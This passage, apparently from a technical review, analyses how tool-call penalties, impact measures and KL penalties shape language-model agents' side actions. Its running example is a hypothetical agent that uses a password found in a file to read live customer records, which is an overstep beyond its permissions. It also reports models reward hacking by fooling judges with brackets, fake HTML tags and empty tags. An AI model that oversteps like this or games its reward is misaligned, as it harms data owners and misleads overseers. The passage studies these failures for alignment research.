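Later tests found different effects of OTC on accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against figures, with and without OTC's efficiency term. Adding the term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two test sets. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently lowers accuracy, citing a 14.2% drop as an example, but a fall from 23.3 to 20.0 is a relative drop of 14.2%, so this may well be the same single AIME problem. *AdaTIR*'s own method, which varies the penalty with the difficulty of the problem, cut calls on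 that exam by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, or two problems.

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative rerun. On questions that typically need one search, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with OTC made 28% fewer calls and lost almost no accuracy (54.97% to 54.90%). On questions that need facts from several pages, it made 35% fewer calls and accuracy fell from 45.40% to 41.27%. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Researchers who rerun a rival's method may not tune it as well as their own, but one would expect accuracy to fall more on tasks where more of the calls are necessary.

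On a long task, OTC barely penalizes an extra action. If the shortest successful repair of the import script took 20 calls, a successful run with 21 calls still gets 0.9993 out of 1. This difference discourages reformatting very slightly. It is too small to stop the agent from making the useful backup, but also too small to prevent the step involving the password.

OTC has a more serious problem when the password is a shortcut, because the first successful run that uses it can set the standard for every other run. If that run takes 14 calls, a successful repair that respects the limits and takes 20 calls now gets 0.96, while the overstepping run gets 1. *CARE-PO* (2026), which trains agents to work at different levels of tool use, makes the related criticism that the fewest-calls standard drifts with the policy because it comes from the policy's own runs.

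### Budgets and difficulty

A developer who knows roughly how many calls a task needs can leave room for some extras. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on simulated services such as email, banking and file storage. Each training task came with a reference solution of $n_{\text{ref}}$ calls, and the agent paid only for calls beyond a budget $B$:

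$$R_{\text{eff}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

With $\beta$ = 0.5, a task that needs 4 calls has a budget of 6. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and the penalty's weight of 0.15, each call beyond the sixth lowers the total reward by 0.0125.

The penalty was meant to correct for another part of the reward, which gave the agent credit for each reference call it reproduced. Making more calls therefore gave it more chances to match one. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) describes the same behaviour in small models. Without a strict penalty, the models hedged by making extra calls, because redundant calls still earned a little reward. A plain success-or-failure reward doesn't encourage unrequested actions in this way.

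To test the budget, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained one model without the penalty and again with a flat budget that allowed no extra calls ($\beta$ = 0). Compared with the full reward, the scores on three benchmarks of tool use changed as follows:

| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Flat budget | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

On two of the three benchmarks, a budget with no slack was worse than no penalty. This fits the break-even rule, since a penalty on every additional call also suppresses useful checks and lookups. The evidence is thin, though, because changing only the model that generated the training data moved the same trained model's BFCL score by 6.4 points, about as much as the largest effect in the table. The team also doesn't report how many calls the penalty saved.

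If the reference repair of the import script has 20 calls, the budget is 30, and the reformatting, the backup and the password all fit within the extra calls allowed without a penalty. The reward also includes a small bonus for the share of calls that use a tool named in the reference solution, which relates more closely to unrequested actions. One call to an unlisted tool in a run of 21 would lower the reward by about 0.01. But the reduction would be the same for a backup tool as for a database client, and there would be no reduction for either if the agent did everything through the same shell.

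The team also filtered its training conversations by checking that passwords and tokens came from an earlier user message or a tool's output. The import agent's password would pass this check because the agent read it in a file.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, vary the charge with the difficulty of the task. Their method, EAPO, makes 16 runs on each question and disables the tools in at least two of them. If a share $d$ of the runs fail, the reward for a run with $m$ calls is

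$$\tilde{R} = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(m-n)}\right]R$$

where $n$ is again the fewest calls in a correct run and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A run without tools escapes the charge. On a question that the model gets wrong 90% of the time, a correct run can lose at most 10% of its reward through extra calls. On one that it gets wrong 10% of the time, it can lose up to 90%. The model is therefore free to try things on hard questions and has to economise on easy ones.

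Compared with plain GRPO, EAPO reduced calls by 18% to 25% on average across nine benchmarks and raised average scores by 7% to 10% in relative terms (4 to 5 points for the two Qwen models). The reduction came mainly from questions that need a search. In maths, the 7-billion-parameter model made slightly more calls with EAPO than with GRPO (0.99 per problem versus 0.96). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the charge, because EAPO also gives more weight, in correct runs, to words the model was unsure of, which might account for part of the improvement.

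Under this design, as the agent with the import script gets better at repairs, $d$ falls and the penalty for making a backup rises. The agent would lose the habit of making backups just as failures become rare, even though a rare failure can still destroy the user's data.

### Teaching from short runs instead of charging

Chen, Zong and colleagues object to putting call counts into the reward at all. A cost, they argue, pays the model to make fewer calls whether or not a particular call was necessary, so the model learns to avoid tools. Their alternative, AKBE, leaves the reward alone. For each question, the model makes some runs with tools and some without, and the training adds one correct run for it to imitate:

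- If only runs with tools succeed, the example is the correct run with the fewest calls.
- If runs without tools succeed, the example is one of those, whether or not the tools also worked.
- If everything fails, there is no example, and only the ordinary reward applies.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, AKBE raised average accuracy across seven question sets by 1.85 points and cut calls by 18%. More than a third of the total gain came from one set, Bamboogle, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points. Gains on the other sets ranged from almost nothing to 2.2 points.

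AKBE's ablation supports the warning about avoiding tools. Removing only the examples of necessary tool use reduced calls to 2.15 per question on the multi-step sets, but it also lowered accuracy to 43.56%, below the 45.40% of plain GRPO. Setting the weight of the imitation term too high had a similar effect. So a method can teach a model to avoid tools even without a penalty in the reward, if all its examples favor avoiding them. *ToolSciVer*, by contrast, gained accuracy with an ordinary OTC penalty. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the training signal also protects the calls that a task needs.

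AKBE and EAPO identify necessary calls by running the model without tools. That works for questions the model might answer from memory. Repairing a script on a disk requires tools, so the import agent's tool-free runs would all fail. AKBE would then train the agent to imitate the successful run with the fewest calls, which could easily be the run with the password.

### Paying for calls

Some developers do the opposite and reward the agent for using tools, at least for a while. Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team describes one such method, SPEAR, in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025). The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with a code interpreter. When the reward did not depend on tool use, the model's early programs often crashed because of missing imports or undefined variables, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text instead. When the team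 added a constant bonus for tool calls, the model learned to code, but it then made so many calls that runs filled the available context before it submitted an answer, and accuracy fell. SPEAR starts with the bonus and gradually removes it.

Compared with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SPEAR raised the success rate from 72.8% to 88.9% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 56.8% to 77.5% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These gains reflect both the reward and SPEAR's other main component, which replays the agent's own successful runs.

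A payment is a per-action cost with a negative $c$. Under the break-even rule, a payment of 0.05 per call would make all three extra actions on the import script more common, including the reformatting. When the payment ends, training again pushes reformatting neither up nor down, so the habit stays at the level it reached. SPEAR's results suggest that charging a cost from the start of training is risky, because an agent that can't yet use its tools has a reason to drop them even without a cost. Developers can vary $c$ during training or adjust it to meet a target, but the same $c$ still applies to every action.

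### Short tasks and no measure of scope

| Method | Change in calls | Change in accuracy | Length of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC, by Wang and colleagues | −23% to −68% | −4.8 to +5.3 points | At most 4 calls |
| OTC, rerun on Qwen3-4B by Chen, Zong and colleagues | −28% to −35% | −0.1 to −4.1 points | About 1–2 calls |
| Budget, by Abdelaziz and colleagues | Not reported | +0.1 to +4.0 points | At most 10 agent turns |
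| EAPO, by Chen, Tang and colleagues | −18% to −25% | +7% to +10% (relative) | About 1–2 calls |
| AKBE, by Chen, Zong and colleagues | −18% | +1.85 points | About 1–3 calls |

(OTC's figures cover its main search and maths results. The budget's accuracy figures compare training with and without the penalty.)

Small penalties and well-chosen examples can evidently remove a good share of redundant calls without much loss, and sometimes with a gain. But the runs are much shorter than a typical software task, which takes 64 turns. In a run of three calls, one needless search is a third of the calls, and a penalty can be large enough to discourage it without outweighing the reward for the task. On a 64-turn task, the same penalty per call could exceed the whole reward. Wang and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work.

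None of these studies reports a side-action rate or any other measure of scope. Most could hardly have measured scope, because an agent answering a factual question with a search engine or a Python interpreter has little opportunity to overstep. The simulated services of Abdelaziz and colleagues, which include bank accounts and inboxes, give an agent many opportunities, but the benchmarks they used scored tool use and task completion. It is therefore unknown whether any of the methods would make an agent overstep less. By the arithmetic in the import script example, they would reduce reformatting, but they would also put the backup at risk and leave the password in use.

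### Charging for what an action changes

If penalizing every action equally is the problem, a developer can give larger penalties to actions with larger effects. The most direct way is to penalize only listed kinds of harmful or rule-breaking actions. In *RLVP* (2026), such a penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold on a benchmark that the model could rarely solve with or without it. Another way is to penalize only steps that a judge considers unnecessary. Both methods need a person to specify the bad actions in advance or a model to identify them during training. Older research tried to avoid this requirement by measuring how much an action changes the world, regardless of the task.

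The best-developed measure is attainable utility preservation (AUP). It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to its task and charges it for changing how well it could achieve them. In the form that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate, the reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

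$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward that the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The numerator measures how much an action raises or lowers these rewards compared with doing nothing, which is the action $a_0$. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The idea is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably also has a large effect on whatever people care about but forgot to put in the reward.

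Suppose the import agent has three auxiliary goals: having the user's old notes, the unrelated file as it is now, and a row of live data. Each goal is worth 1, minus about 1% for each step the agent would need to reach it. If the agent does nothing, the first two are worth 1 and the third is worth 0.98, because the agent would have to log in and run a query. With these invented values and $\lambda$ = 1, the charges are as follows.

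| Extra action | Effect on the auxiliary goals | Charge | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the old notes | Notes can't be recovered: 1 → 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Reformatting an unrelated file | One step to undo: 1 → 0.99 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Copying the data first | None | 0 | 0.03 |
| Logging in with the password, only to read | Live data one step nearer: 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

In the first three rows, AUP distinguishes between actions that a uniform penalty would treat alike. Its penalty would stop the agent from deleting the notes even if the deletion helped a little, say by freeing disk space. The backup incurs no penalty, and reformatting incurs almost none, which seems right for an action that anyone can undo.

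AUP can still penalize the backup, because it penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals as well as losses. If a nightly job might corrupt the data, for example, making a copy would help an agent whose auxiliary goal was to keep the data intact. According to Overman and Bayati, penalizing both helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. A related measure, relative reachability, penalizes an action only when it makes states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been, so it would penalize the loss of the notes but not the backup.

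Neither measure deters the agent from using the password. Reading rows from a database changes almost nothing that the agent could do later, and the agent could have logged in at any time, so waiting would have left it with the same options. To make the charge exceed the gain of 0.30, $\lambda$ would have to be about 90. At that strength, any edit that set one of the goals back by a single step would also incur a charge of 0.30, and the repair consists of edits. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training networks to preserve care for others, identifies the underlying limit, which is that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. AUP therefore doesn't count what customers lose when the agent reads their records.

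A developer could add an auxiliary goal such as keeping the live data unread. But that means writing down one of the limits of the request, and a direct penalty for logging in would be simpler. A cost based on changes to the environment suits deletions, overwritten files and altered settings, but it would miss many other oversteps. This gap is large in practice, because unauthorised access to data was the most common kind of overstep in Cao and colleagues' tests.

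### From SafeLife to language models

Researchers developed these measures on small grid worlds, long before anyone trained language models as agents. The main move to a more complex environment was SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The player moves through the grid to complete a task and can destroy nearby patterns just by walking past them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

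In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used AUP to train agents on four SafeLife tasks. Surprisingly, a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agents to complete the tasks and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead. Turner explains in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that SafeLife was a much harder test than the earlier grid worlds. The grid worlds had a handful of fixed levels with one possible side effect each, whereas SafeLife generates its levels at random, offers many opportunities for damage and lets the damage spread over time.

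Damage in SafeLife is always a changed pattern on the grid. The game has no private records or permissions, so it can't be used to test whether an agent oversteps by reading something without changing it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language-model agent with AUP or relative reachability. Overman and Bayati came closest. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and use the penalty to choose among a model's proposed actions while it works, not to train it. One likely reason is that $Q_i$ is hard to estimate. In a game, a network can learn how well the agent could pursue another goal from each position. For an agent with access to a shell and a company's files, the developer would need such estimates for every intermediate state of every run, and it isn't obvious which auxiliary goals to use.

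*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that work on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly dealt with evaluation, or with guards that block calls at run time. The paper also describes an existing, cruder measure. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's provider can label it as, for example, read-only or destructive. A developer could set the penalty for each call by its label, with no auxiliary goals to estimate. But the labels are only advisory, and no single label fits a shell, which can both list files and erase them. On the import script, these penalties would also rank the two useful actions wrongly, because querying customer records with the password is read-only and would get a smaller penalty than the backup, which writes to the disk.

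## Penalising distance from a reference policy

A KL penalty compares an agent's action with what an earlier copy of the same model would have done, rather than with doing nothing, as AUP and similar methods do. The developer freezes this copy, called the reference policy, usually just before reinforcement learning starts. During training, the model loses reward as its probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. If the earlier model seldom logged in with passwords it happened to find, the penalty reduces the trained model's reward when it starts doing so often, without the developer having to write a rule against it.

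Developers first used the penalty when training on human feedback, where the score comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model is most accurate on answers like the ones it learned from, so developers kept the policy close to the model that wrote those answers.

### The best policy for one decision

Let $V(a)$ be the expected reward after action $a$, $\pi(a)$ the probability that the trained policy gives it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ the probability that the reference gives it. With a KL penalty, training maximises

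$$\sum_a \pi(a)V(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ, and $\beta$ sets its price. To find the best policy, add a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero:

$$V(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

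Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{V(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{V(b)/\beta}}$$

The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by reward. If two actions have the same expected reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them is the same as in the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as the baseline for its experiments and shows that it holds for every positive $\beta$.

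For an extra action that the agent can take or leave, the odds of taking it are the reference's odds times $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is how much the action raises the chance of success. On the import script, with invented reference rates:

| Extra action | Gap | Reference rate | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting an unrelated file | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
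| Copying the data first | 0.03 | 20% | 20.5% | 25% | 83% |
| Using the password it found | 0.30 | 2% | 2.7% | 29% | nearly 100% |

Reformatting returns to 20% whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty can undo a chance increase in a neutral habit, but it can't push the habit below the reference's rate. Reference policies often have bad habits, since even current models overstepped in 10.5–26.6% of runs in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Where those oversteps don't affect success, the best policy under a KL penalty oversteps as often as the reference.

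A per-action cost stops the agent from making the backup as soon as the cost exceeds 0.03. Under a KL penalty, however, the trained agent always takes a useful precaution at least as often as the reference policy does.

The password is the difficult case because a penalty with $\beta$ = 1 limits its use to 2.7% of runs but would suppress a legitimate skill just as much. Suppose the agent could also reach a success rate of 0.90 by writing a small test file that reproduces the failure, and that the reference does this in 2% of runs. The gap and the reference rate are the same as for the password, so the last row of the table applies to this skill too.

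Keeping the password overstep below 5% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.32. If the reference completes a different task in only 1% of runs, and the result depends only on the agent's choices, the best policy at the same $\beta$ would complete it in just 19%. A penalty strong enough to keep the overstep that rare would therefore also prevent much of what reinforcement learning is meant to teach.

GRPO makes the penalty weaker than its nominal value. It divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, but usually subtracts the KL term without dividing it. If the import agent uses the password in nearly every run, its success rate is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so dividing turns the gap of 0.30 into 1. At a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1, the agent then ends up using the password in nearly 100% of runs instead of 29%.

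### A charge that grows with distance

The per-action cost changed the expected push on an extra action by a fixed amount $c$. A KL penalty replaces $c$ with a charge that depends on how far the habit has already moved. Writing $z$ for the log-odds of the action and $z_{\text{ref}}$ for its log-odds in the reference,

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)\left[\,p - 0.60 - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

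The penalty is zero when the policy takes the action as often as the reference policy does, and it grows as the action becomes more common. If the action becomes rarer than in the reference, the penalty becomes a bonus. Outcome reward alone does not push the action's rate back toward the reference rate.

The force is useful only if $\beta$ is large enough. Suppose reformatting has drifted from its reference rate of 20% up to 50%. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the force back toward 20% is about 0.035 per group of eight runs, while the noise is 0.18 per group. The accumulated force exceeds the accumulated noise after roughly 27 groups. At $\beta$ = 0.001, that takes about 270,000 groups, which is longer than most training lasts.

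Even a strong penalty doesn't prevent every kind of accidental reinforcement. If the reference policy already reformats more often in careful runs than in hasty ones, reformatting still spreads as careful runs become more common. The penalty doesn't reduce reformatting within either style, because the rate there still matches the reference policy's.

### Why a rare action is cheap

The KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of how rare an action was. Suppose the reference uses the password in 0.1% of runs and training raises this to 50%. The divergence for that decision is

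$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.8$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At $\beta$ = 0.001, this costs 0.003 of reward. The extra successes are worth about 0.15, or more than fifty times as much. Going from one run in a million to every run would cost 13.8 nats, which at the same $\beta$ is still only 0.014.

Harmless changes can easily add more to the penalty. If the agent writes 20,000 tokens in a run, and training has altered its phrasing by an average of 0.005 nats per token, the phrasing adds 100 nats. Going from using the password in one run in a thousand to using it in every run adds 6.9. A developer who watched only the total divergence would hardly notice the overstep, and raising $\beta$ to reduce the total would mostly reward the agent for keeping its old phrasing.

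### Evidence from exploited rewards

Experiments on KL penalties mostly test whether a model exploits a flawed reward, and none of those below reports a side-action rate. They are still informative about oversteps because exploiting a reward, like using the password, is rare under the reference policy and well rewarded. But an exploit usually makes the work worse, so researchers can detect it with a more accurate measure of success. Such a measure would not reveal that an agent had used the password, because the agent does repair the script.

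In the standard experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model to represent people's true preferences and trained policies against other reward models trained to imitate it (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2023). As policy training continued, the imitating model's score kept rising, while the first model's score peaked and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the first model's score.

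*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of this experiment, with newer models and the same result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b provided the true scores. The team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict these scores on a scale from 0 to 9 without writing out reasoning, then used it as the judge in training Llama-3.1-8B to answer general requests. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight, the Llama model exploited the judge in a similar way, and its true score declined.

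Even the heaviest of these weights, $\beta$ = 0.1, was light. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so under the formula for the best policy, an answer that scores one standard deviation above another has its relative odds multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Weights in this range didn't stop the exploit in the sweep. A much heavier weight might have stopped it, but would probably have stopped most of the learning too.

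Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the penalty did help when they trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judged the answer. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on test problems.

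| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's true accuracy collapsed to 1.9%, and the KL penalty raised it to 55.5%. With the rule-based reward, however, the penalty cost the smaller model 7.9 points and gave the larger one nothing. (The figures for the smaller model are averages of three runs, while the larger one has no error estimate.)

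The two studies used different judges and tasks, so their results can both be right. A KL penalty may also slow an exploit without preventing it. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, which gives a slow exploit time to spread.

Both results apply only partly to oversteps. The unit tests in the import example are more like the rule than the judge, because they measure success accurately. With the rule, the penalty only hurt accuracy. The maths problems can't show whether it also made the models less inclined to do things nobody asked for.

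### Gradient regularisation

The last column of the table comes from a method that needs no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits, such as a string of brackets that happens to confuse a judge, often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to the model would lose most of the score. Good answers should sit on broad plateaus, since many variations of a good answer are also good.

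The gradient of the reward tends to be large around sharp peaks, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the gradient's length. At each step, it computes the gradient, shifts the weights a little in that direction, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to move the weights towards regions where the gradient is smaller. In one set of maths experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added about 1% to the total time because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

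Gradient regularisation also beat a KL penalty on general requests. After training without a penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers won 44.2% of comparisons with reference answers. The figure was 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. GPT-4.1 nano judged these comparisons and had also supplied the training preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues' method is less promising against the import agent's use of the password. The agent could connect with any of several database clients and run many different queries, and nearly all of them would help with the repair. The overstep is therefore probably in a flat region, where small changes in the agent's behaviour barely change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat region in which the reward is wrong, although they did not observe this.

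### When the penalty protects the wrong habits

A KL penalty can also block an improvement. Li and colleagues studied this using a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, 64 multiplication questions and 100 possible answers, a setting small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over questions.

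The two accepted answers to a question earn the same reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty leaves the wrong answer's share unchanged. Training without the penalty reduced that share by 10.4 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, because the other 63 questions penalised the same answer and all the questions shared the same weights. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 kept the share at its starting value, and overall accuracy was 0.821, compared with 0.978 without the penalty.

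By contrast, when all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, GRPO with no KL penalty raised that answer's share by 66 points. Staying near the reference policy would have prevented most of this increase.

An agent's habits could follow the same pattern. If reformatting an unrelated file breaks a test in many repositories, training on those repositories would probably also make the agent reformat less often when it works on the import script, and a strong KL penalty would prevent that improvement. If reformatting helped in most repositories, the same penalty would help keep the habit from becoming more common on the import script. The result comes from a toy model with two-digit answers, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a real agent.

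### Moving the reference

If the penalty limits the model's improvement too much, a developer can periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested these reference resets on summarising Reddit posts, using a large reward model's preferences as the true ones. The table shows how often a model's summary beat the reference summary.

| Model | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
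|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues calculate that if each round of training reaches its optimum, $i$ rounds lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In their experiments, lowering $\beta$ didn't work as well as the resets. They attribute the difference to the long rounds, which give the policy time during training to settle in flatter regions, where the reward model was also more accurate.

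The calculation is discouraging for oversteps. With $\beta$ = 1, the password's probability rises from 2% to 2.7% after one round, 29% after ten, and close to 100% after a hundred. Each round multiplies the odds by the same modest factor, and no single comparison between the policy and its latest reference looks alarming.

Resets also preserve accidental changes. If the reformatting rate drifts from 20% to 35% by chance and the developer then resets the reference, the penalty starts to discourage moves away from 35%. A developer who wants resets for their effect on learning could also keep the original reference and compare the agent's side actions with the original's, although none of these experiments tried this.

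### Why recent training recipes drop the penalty

Several recent recipes have no KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards so that the model could move further from its starting point. *DAPO* also leaves it out. The penalty was a defence against errors in a learned reward model, and a program that checks a maths answer or runs unit tests makes fewer such errors. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it didn't improve performance. Using it also takes extra computation, since the frozen copy has to process every run to supply its probabilities.

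These are good reasons if the aim is a high score on an accurate test. They are weaker for an agent with access to someone's files, because letting all its other habits drift isn't safe even if success is measured perfectly.

Other teams keep a small penalty for stability, as the Kimi team did. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL models, which process images and text, to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. Training easily collapsed with $\beta$ = 0 but not with $\beta$ = 0.0001. They suggest this may be specific to their type of problem, as other teams had removed the penalty without trouble.

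A KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001 can't restrain any behaviour that earns reward, since a reward gap of 0.30 would multiply the odds of an overstep by $e^{3000}$. The penalty may have prevented the collapse because collapsing earns no reward, so even a tiny penalty was enough to discourage it. Liao and colleagues still saw their models exploit the reward. One model that was supposed to describe what it observed before answering sometimes submitted empty tags, and when the team added a reward for length, it added more tags. A stable training run with a KL penalty therefore doesn't show that the penalty is restraining oversteps.

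### Objections from theory

The protection a KL penalty can offer depends on how much probability the reference policy gives to bad actions. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine a reference policy that has learned to imitate a trustworthy person. A good imitator has to be uncertain about what that person would do, particularly in situations its training data didn't cover, so it gives some probability to bad behaviour. An agent can then behave badly and incur only a small KL penalty.

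The core of the argument takes two lines. Suppose the imitator's predictions are a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the person, and hypothesis $h$ has weight $w$. The mixture then gives every sequence of actions at least $w$ times the probability that $h$ gives it. A policy that behaves exactly as $h$ predicts therefore has

$$\text{KL}(h\,\|\,\text{mixture}) \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

for the entire run. If the reference gives a weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that careful engineers use any credentials they find, an agent can do so throughout the run for at most 6.9 nats, however many logins that involves. Cohen and colleagues show that simple strategies are especially cheap, because a sensible imitator can't give them very low weights. They considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full problem, but regarded a fine-tuning experiment as evidence that it could matter in practice.

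A KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers scores whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance that a score is too high by more than $M$ is $1/M^2$. Errors above 10,000 then occur in one run in a hundred million. A policy that produces them in 1% of runs has moved only about 0.13 nats from the reference, yet its average score has risen by at least 100, and it may be no more useful than before. A KL penalty works much better if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed.

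This objection doesn't apply to an agent whose reward is 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, since the error in that reward can never exceed 1. It could apply to an agent trained on an uncapped score, such as profit or a learned rating.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising differences in how much time the agent and the reference policy spend in each situation. A standard KL penalty instead compares the probabilities of their actions, given the situation the agent is in. Once the import agent has logged in to the live database, running a query is the obvious next step, and the reference policy would do the same. The standard penalty therefore penalises the login but hardly penalises what follows. Under the proposed penalty, every step inside the database counts as a departure from the reference policy.

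They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which divides the squared change in probability by the original probability. The difference is large for rare situations:

| Change in the share of runs | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 50% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| From 0.1% to 50% | 2.8 | 249 |

The KL penalty is about 12 times as large for the rare case as for the common one, and the chi-squared penalty is over 400 times as large. This would penalise the login heavily without penalising every change of phrasing. But it would also penalise the small test file that reproduces the failure, because the reference rarely reaches that situation either. And for an agent with a shell, it isn't obvious how to estimate the time that the reference would spend in each possible state of a computer.

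### Using the reference to correct the reward

All these penalties need a reference whose behaviour is worth preserving. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address the case where no good reference exists. Their method trains a policy on the developer's flawed reward, then collects runs from both that policy and a mediocre but safe reference. People choose the run they prefer in each pair, and a network learns a correction to the reward from their choices. The cycle then repeats.

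When the developer's reward ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the rejected run over raising that of the preferred one. In the import script example, a person might compare a run that used the password with one that worked from test files, and choose the second. The correction would then reduce the reward for logging in but leave the agent free to depart from the reference policy in other ways.

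Unlike a KL penalty, this adds information about scope to the reward. In tests on simulated control problems designed to encourage exploits, the method matched or outperformed alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences from the true reward instead of collecting them from people. A real person would have to compare two long logs that both end in a working import script and notice the line with the login.

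## Step-by-step judges that flag out-of-scope actions

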